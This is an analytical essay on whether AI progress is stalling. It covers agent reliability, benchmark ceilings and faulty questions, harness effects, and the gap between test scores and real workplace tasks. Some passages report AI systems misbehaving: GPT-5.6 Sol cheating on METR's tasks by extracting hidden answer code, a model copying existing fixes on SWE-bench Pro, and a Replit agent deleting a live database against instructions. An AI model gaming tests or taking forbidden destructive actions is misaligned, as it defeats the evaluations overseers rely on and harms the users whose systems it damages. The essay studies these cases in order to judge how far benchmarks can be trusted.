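The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web browsing, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, such as changing a booking. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Every agent did each task five times. The researchers also rewrote the instructions with typos and abbreviations, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to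 100.

The researchers conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools but less well with rephrased instructions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, and the table below shows them for three agents. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because a good average could hide rare disasters.

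| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Telling successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The comparison understates how much reliability improves. Even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness, so that measure had almost no room to rise. An agent that nearly always fails also counts as consistent. The most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 58% smaller than the least accurate agent's, and its share of failed tasks is 70% smaller. By these measures, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but not by much.

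The last row shows a more serious weakness. It gives the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, hardly better than chance. Its predictability score of 0.81 is close to what an agent with 80% accuracy would get by reporting full confidence every time, about 0.80. The most reliable agent fails more often, but its confidence helps predict whether it has succeeded, so an employer who sends doubtful cases to a person might well prefer it.

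The first version of the study made consistency look worse than it was because the researchers' formula wrongly gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs didn't all end the same way. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores of 30% to 75% for consistent outcomes in *New Paper*, their February 2026 post about that version. After the correction, the scores on the tracker run from 55% to 87%. The team also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers online. The results still come from two benchmarks, one of them tiny. Each was run with a single software setup, and a language model judged safety.

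Errors can be random on one kind of work and predictable on another. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded in about 78% of single attempts on TaxBench, a set of real tax tasks, and passed all five attempts about 29% of the time, as it would if its errors were independent. However, the benchmark's makers may have calculated the second figure from the first, in which case it isn't evidence about the errors. On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 37% of single attempts and passed all four about 21% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given 2%. The model solves some banking tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, so a bank that identified the first group could safely hand it over.

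### Why jobs lag behind tasks

Most jobs involve many tasks, and a poor result in one can spoil the others. Michael Kremer modelled this in "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. Errors compound over steps in a similar way, but Kremer used the model to study which workers and firms end up together.

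How reliably staff do the other tasks also affects which firms can use an unreliable machine. Suppose a project worth $10,000 consists of ten tasks, each of which can ruin it. A model could do one task for $250 less than a person, but with 95% reliability instead of 99%. If the staff do the other nine tasks with 99% reliability, using the model lowers the project's expected value by $365, so it isn't worth the saving. If they do them with only 90% reliability, the loss is $155 and the switch is worthwhile. Firms with the most careful staff may therefore be the last to hand over a task, because the model's mistakes are more likely to ruin projects that would otherwise have succeeded.

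Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the model to AI in "O-Ring Automation" (2026). They add that a worker who gives up some tasks has more time for the rest and does them better. An analyst who splits 40 hours evenly over five tasks spends eight on each. If AI takes over two, she can spend over 13 hours on each of the other three. This can raise her value to the firm, so partial automation may increase wages. Automating one task also changes how much the firm gains from automating the next. A firm might therefore decline to automate either of two tasks alone and then automate both at once, even though the technology improved smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts which add up the automatable tasks in a job overstate how many workers AI will displace.

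Even when mistakes in one task don't ruin the others, the slowest part of a job limits total output. Economists call such parts weak links. If AI did half of a job instantly and for free, the worker could produce at most twice as much.

Software may already show this effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, they found that AI coding agents increased coding activity by as much as 180% but product releases by only 30%, with no appreciable effect on how much people used apps. Coding 2.8 times as fast would increase releases by about 30% if coding made up 36% of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before.

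The essay attributes the gap largely to unreliability, which forces people to keep checking what agents produce. Developers have had more time than most workers to adapt to AI, so the usual explanation, that firms need years to reorganise, fits them less well. But even if the agents never made a mistake, the figures would be the same if output were limited by the steps people still have to do, such as deciding what to build, testing it with customers and agreeing to ship it. Some of the extra activity may also be code that nobody needed. The two percentages can't separate these explanations, but a study that measured how long developers spend reviewing agents' code could.

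### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

Self-driving cars are the best-known case in which rare errors held back automation for years after impressive demonstrations. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of the project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024.

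A taxi company saves almost nothing by using a self-driving car while a safety driver sits in it, because that person costs about as much as a taxi driver. In the handover condition, *c* is nearly equal to *H*. The company saves money only when the car can drive alone, which requires its errors to be extremely rare. For comparison, crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven.

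One bad error can also have consequences for a company far beyond the immediate damage. In October 2023, a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision work from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow progress towards safety a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla added two or three nines in his five years there. Rabanser and colleagues expect the same pattern in AI agents. They think unsupervised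 high-stakes work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that.

A distant threshold doesn't mean that progress has plateaued. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same work and effort is constant, the error rate falls tenfold at regular intervals, which is rapid progress. Waymo's reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles roughly fit that pattern. Its test drivers had to take over about once every 1,200 miles in the period to late 2015 and about once every 30,000 miles in 2020, or a tenfold improvement every three and a half years. People waiting for a ride saw no change in those years. These figures are only a rough guide, because companies decide which takeovers to count and the routes changed.

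The service then grew quickly. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. In a peer-reviewed study, Waymo's own researchers examined 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

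Much office work can be handed to a system less reliable than driving requires. A reviewer can read a draft in two minutes after the model has finished, whereas a safety driver has to watch the whole journey. Most mistakes in a document do no harm until someone sends it. Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review for the wide use of coding assistants that are far from reliable. Office tasks also vary more in how much harm an error does, so firms can start with the tasks where it does the least. A new model can also reach every office on the day of its release, while Waymo has to buy cars and prepare for each new city.

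The comparison with cars holds better when an agent acts without review. Rabanser and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Karpathy likewise said that a single mistake in software can expose the personal data of millions of people. Firms seem cautious about letting agents act without review. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

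Rare errors are hard to measure in offices, as they are on roads. In "Driving to Safety" (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. By the same arithmetic, a firm needs about 300 tasks in a row without an error to show that a model's error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month can collect that evidence in days if it quickly finds out which ones were wrong. A company that makes one regulatory filing a month would need 25 years to make 300, so it will have to rely on other firms' results or on the supplier's promise to pay for mistakes.

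## When is a flat curve the fault of the measure?

A model's test score depends partly on the questions, the scoring rules and the software that connects the model to the test. Any of these can flatten a curve while models are still improving. For example, all-or-nothing scoring can hide partial progress.

### Scores close to the maximum

No model can score above 100%, so a curve of percentages has to level off as it gets close, however fast the models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a model's score on a test with an S-shaped curve:

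$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is larger if the tasks are all about equally hard. The score in log-odds is *α*(*C* − *D*), so a steady rise in capability produces a straight line. A single number can't fully capture capability, but the formula gives a quick way to check whether a flat curve is the fault of the measure.

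MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, is a good series to convert. Lee gives its scores and notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The last two columns exclude the faulty questions and assume that models got all of them wrong.

| Model | Score | Failure rate, all questions | Failure rate, sound questions | Log-odds, sound questions |
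|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 56.1% | 53% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 13.6% | 7.6% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.7% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 90.2% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 3.3 |

The failure rate on sound questions fell by more than half between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, even though progress looks like a plateau in percentage points, with gains shrinking from 42.5 to 2.3 and then 1.5. In log-odds, the last two gains were about equal. Progress still slowed on that scale, from about 0.9 a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to only 0.4 a year afterwards.

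The result also depends on how many questions are faulty. Failures on the sound questions would have fallen by 44% between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 if 5% of the questions were faulty, and by 68% if 8% were. Lee adds that score differences this small could be random noise. When scores are near the ceiling, converting them can therefore show that the scale obscures progress, but not how fast the models are improving.

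The choice of scale also matters when scores are well below the ceiling. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a post criticizing METR's chart, points out that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's tasks. This modest rise corresponds to a roughly threefold increase in time horizon.

A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 tests of language models and found signs of saturation in nearly half, more often in older ones. It distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are tied but well below the maximum. The distinction matters when looking for a plateau, because a tie at 40% could reflect a limit of the models, while a tie at 92% probably doesn't.

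Their index can't tell the two apart. It measures only how close together the five best scores are, so a tie at 40% also counts as saturation. It also treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22, which makes ties easier to find. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five, though the ranking of tests from least to most saturated hardly changed.

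Models tied on a saturated test can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly, and collected correct solutions to them from the next half-year's models. The newer models had identical scores on this work. A language model compared the solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how well each newer model would do on harder questions. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error was about a fifth of what it would have been if the researchers had assumed that every new model was as capable as the average older one.

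The method isn't dependable yet. In maths and science, it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method missed the kind of advance forecasters would most want to detect.

### Faulty questions

Faulty questions can put the highest possible score far below 100%. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming agents, has 500 problems taken from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

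The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests require a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another problem describes only one of the three bugs that its tests cover.

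If no model can pass those 82 problems and the other 418 are sound, the highest possible score is 83.6%. The failure rate on the sound problems would then have fallen from about 10% to 3% in six months, which is rapid progress.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice less than five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than the roughly 70% a model would get by solving every sound task and no broken ones.

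Part of the explanation is that some faults make a task too easy. OpenAI's auditing agents judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, including 4.1% whose main fault was tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI's engineers put the figures at 34.1% and 9.4%. A model that passed all the sound tasks and all those with thin tests would score about 77% by the agents' count or 75% by the engineers'. The rest of the 80.3% score must come from guessing unstated requirements, knowing the answer in advance, or passing tasks that the auditors wrongly called broken.

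FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished problems that take mathematicians hours or days, had a similar share of faults. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that models had solved 57% of the problems in the main set at least once. It estimated that the total would stay below 70% no matter how many times the models tried, and it allowed that up to 10% of problems might be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that in June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

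Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the correction, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. The old test had therefore ranked models reasonably well, but some of the problems that seemed too hard for them probably had wrong answers in the answer key.

A good place to start looking for faulty questions is among the tasks that every company's best model fails every time. If several models independently give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be incorrect.

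### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can only estimate one if its task suite includes tasks that the model fails. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. METR's Joel Becker, quoted by Lee, said that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

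A lack of hard tasks can also make an estimate too high. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task the model can do when it has to answer immediately, without written reasoning. On 31 sets of short-answer questions, many of which Astra had nearly mastered, the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate dropped to 19 minutes.

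In June 2026, METR (2026) published three different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counts attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
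|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual method puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and below Anthropic's later Claude Mythos. This method counts every attempt in which the model cheats as a failure, although the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. The resulting number could therefore suggest that progress had stopped for four months even if it hadn't. Leaving those attempts out removes several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which explains the enormous interval.

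METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That judgement may well be right, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't show whether the trend has continued.

Readers can often tell from the confidence interval that a measure is too imprecise to show whether progress has stopped. If the interval for a new model's time horizon runs from 5 to 40 hours, the model may be no better than an earlier one with a 12-hour horizon, or its horizon may be more than three times as long.

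### The software between the model and the test

In an interactive test, a program called a harness sends the model the current situation, carries out its moves and determines what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long.

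| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and at a lower cost.

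OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this can happen, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra also found a large effect.

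A harness can therefore hide progress if it keeps newer models from using their improved abilities. A change of harness can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain.

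ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers get. A change in scores over time may be due to a change of harness, so whether the old and new models used the same one is worth checking first.

### Why the newest public model can mislead

A model with a higher version number isn't always an attempt to build the most capable system possible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times more than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that some people took this as a sign that scaling was dead.

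Epoch AI instead argues that developers had found better methods of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. As a rough illustration, $2 million of the new post-training and $20 million of initial training could match a model that needed $200 million of initial training with the old methods. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could spare while competitors were catching up. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

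If Epoch is right, GPT-5's performance is weak evidence of what a much larger training run would have achieved. A disappointing result could still indicate that larger runs had become too slow or expensive to be worthwhile, which would matter to a forecaster. Comparing models with similar prices or training costs helps separate these possibilities.

Public charts also leave out models that companies have trained but not released. METR evaluates some models before release but publishes their time horizons only once the models are public, and it skips some releases. A constant delay between training and release doesn't change the slope of a chart, but a growing delay flattens it. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and releases each one immediately. If it then starts holding every model for four months of safety testing, the public will see no new model for seven months,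 even though development hasn't slowed. Plotting models by the date they finished training, when companies disclose it, removes this false pause.

### Scores that rise without useful gains

All of these explanations can be misused to dismiss real evidence of a slowdown. Tests can also overstate progress, and SWE-bench Verified erred in both directions. Its problems come from public code that many companies use for training, and OpenAI found signs that every leading model it examined had been trained on some of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the official fix word for word when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case using information about a later version of the software.

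Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the whole six-month gain. If a model scored 80.9% but 31 of its passes were on faulty problems, it would have failed about 11% of the sound ones, and so done no better than a model that scored 74.9% without passing any faulty problems. The same flattening curve could therefore reflect either a two-thirds cut in failures or no improvement at all.

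Companies can also raise a score by training on similar tasks, without having seen the questions themselves. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range, so passing one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and many concerned cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which companies want their models to be good at anyway.

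The post suggests that METR's choice of curve might produce the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend. The post's author largely accepted this but still considered the overlap with companies' priorities a serious problem, although the post doesn't claim that any company trained for METR's chart. The best check is a new test of the same skill, built after the models finished training.

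Cheating can inflate a score if nobody checks for it. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit of the coding test SWE-bench Pro by the makers of Cursor, who also develop their own models. For 63% of the tasks it passed, Claude Opus 4.8 had found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions.

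The score fell much less than the 63% might suggest, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Looking up an existing fix is also sensible at work. It inflates the score only when the score is meant to measure how well a model handles faults that nobody has fixed yet.

More spending per question can raise a score even if the model doesn't change. In Epoch AI's tests in 2025, GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath with the usual limit on how much text it could process and 29% with a limit ten times higher. Given 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 46% of them at least once. A chart that switched between these measures would show a gain of up to 21 points from one unchanged model. The 46% is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer among the 32 attempts. The gains from extra attempts also shrink quickly. The second attempt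 added 5.4 percentage points, while the last 16 together added 1.5.

### What would make a flat curve convincing?

A flat curve is good evidence of a plateau if the test leaves room for higher scores, uses the same questions each time, none of which the models saw in training, runs and scores every model the same way, and includes the cost of each attempt in its results. Few tests meet all these conditions, partly because the conditions conflict.

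A test that never changes will eventually become too easy. Its makers can add harder questions, but they then need to run some older models on the new version. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a lower score reflects a worse model or a harder test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* helps by placing models and tests on a common scale.

Keeping questions secret makes it harder to train models on them, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were no more resistant than public ones to saturation (becoming too easy), although only 4 of their 60 tests were private.

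Running every model the same way can put some at a disadvantage, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, instead uses each model's best score on a test across different settings. This keeps a badly chosen setting from lowering a model's score, but models tested with more settings have more chances of a high score.

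The corrected version of FrontierMath meets many of the conditions. All but 12 of its 338 problems are private, and every model gets the same instructions and a limit of a million tokens per problem, which roughly caps the cost. But Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. The hardest section was also close to its ceiling from the start. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it in June 2026, leaving only about five private problems unsolved.

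Suppose older models score 20%, 30% and 40% on a carefully checked test with new, private questions, so the test can clearly detect progress. Several companies' next models, all run with the same harness and at the same cost per question, then score between 39% and 41%. This plateau would be more convincing because none of the faults described above would easily explain it. A forecaster should take it seriously as evidence about the kind of work the test covers.

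## Do gains on tests carry over to ordinary work?

Test scores can also keep rising while models improve slowly, or not at all, at ordinary work. This would be a partial plateau, and the current case for it is stronger than for any other kind of plateau, because some of the evidence comes from organisations whose own charts show rapid progress. Most tests use tasks whose answers a program can check. Much knowledge work depends instead on judgment, such as deciding which project to pursue, and it may take months to learn whether a decision was good.

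### METR's November 2026 results

METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers both kinds of work and shows that the trend continued on checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In February, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours. If the working week is also a 50% horizon, the rise to about 40 hours by September is a little under two doublings in seven months, close to the earlier pace of one every four months.

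The drop in doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 is weak evidence of acceleration, because METR also changed its tasks. When METR revised them in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Its estimate of the time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. In addition, most of the figures in the newest suite for how long tasks take people are estimates, according to Faisal.

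Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations (tests of AI models) for its researchers to use, which involves deciding what is worth measuring. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both findings can be true if a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR to run.

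In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The arguments may be the set of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 in September.

The grades suggest that models got better at designing evaluations over the past year. But "clearly below" and "borderline above" only rank the models and don't measure the gaps between them, so no one can calculate a doubling time from them. There are also few such tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

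### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's November 2026 figures come from tasks that its employees gave to agents as part of their work. The table adds success rates from TechRadar and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) to those already mentioned.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate without human help |
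|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

The categories probably overlap, since some are much broader than others.

An advantage of real tasks over tests is that nobody chose them because a program could score them. But employees choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that they may have changed the mix as models improved. By mid-October, more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once. People who delegate that much may be handing over harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. They may also have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would exaggerate it. Running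 March's models and October's models on the same sample of tasks would remove this doubt.

The published success rates allow a rough calculation of time horizons. It treats two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7, then fits a curve of the kind METR uses through the two points. Because two points are very few, the table shows the result both with a separate slope for each month and with the average slope for both months.

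| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| 50% horizon, same slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 4.1-fold |
| 80% horizon, same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4.1-fold |

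The 50% horizon in October is between two and three hours either way. The 80% horizon is much less certain, because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. Over seven months, it either hardly changed or quadrupled. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 60 minutes would help show which, and they matter more to an employer than another record on long tasks.

Google has begun to release similar data in the model card (the document that describes a model's tests and limits) for Gemini 4 Argon. Citing an analysis by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, Faisal reports that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

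### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these records with the horizons that forecasters infer from tests. He estimates a model's 80% horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the relationship between such scores and METR's results. For OpenAI, the estimate is 33 times the horizon in the company's records, and for Google it is 41 times.

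He gets larger ratios from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Its projections are 111 times the records at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. He also estimates that the best models available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of the real horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

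In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) wrote that he expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". But he objects to treating a horizon from checkable tests as a measure of what agents can do in a real research group, and then extrapolating from it. He argues that the gap between performance on these tests and in real research is growing.

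Naam lists three objections that critics have raised. They concern the index, possible differences between companies, and tasks that no agent could have completed.

#### Does the index exaggerate the gap?

Converting an index score into hours requires a stable relationship between the two. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of a constant size, like degrees Celsius. Ten points at the top of an index may therefore represent a larger or smaller improvement than ten points at the bottom.

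An error in the score itself can't explain a 33-fold gap, because it would have to be implausibly large. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If time horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to nearly five points, and a 33-fold gap to more than 23. The conversion from scores to hours is a bigger concern. METR's earlier tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models, so we have to extrapolate the conversion beyond the reliable data.

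METR's own results suggest that the conversion overestimates the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about four hours by September, compared with the 26.7 hours the conversion gives. Four hours is still about 20 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and about 27 times his estimate for Google.

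A comparison at 50% success doesn't need the index. METR's working week of about 40 hours is 16 to 18 times the 2.2 to 2.5 hours calculated from OpenAI's records. So the ratios above 100 depend heavily on the choice of forecast, but the gap is at least 15-fold with or without the index.

#### Is Anthropic far ahead?

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail about its internal work than OpenAI has. If Anthropic's agents do real work much better than its rivals' agents, Naam has understated what the best systems can do.

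METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. That conclusion covers well-defined tasks, and METR warns that the index behind it consists of easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement. Anthropic's staff also said that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working alone. Faster progress on tests can't show that Anthropic has closed the gap between tests and ordinary work, and could even mean that the gap is widening.

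Some direct evidence suggests that Anthropic's models have the same weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index. One research organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the result makes it less likely that the problem is confined to OpenAI's and Google's models.

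The forecasters whom Naam criticises drew the opposite conclusion from the events of that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that METR's report on Anthropic was the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm about AI research. The article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, as saying that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seems likely in 2027 after all. The public cannot see the evidence that would best test this view, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

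#### Were some tasks impossible?

An agent may fail a real task because nobody gave it the necessary password, or because the experiment it had to run could never have worked. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite. A company's records will contain some, so even a perfect agent would not succeed at every task in them.

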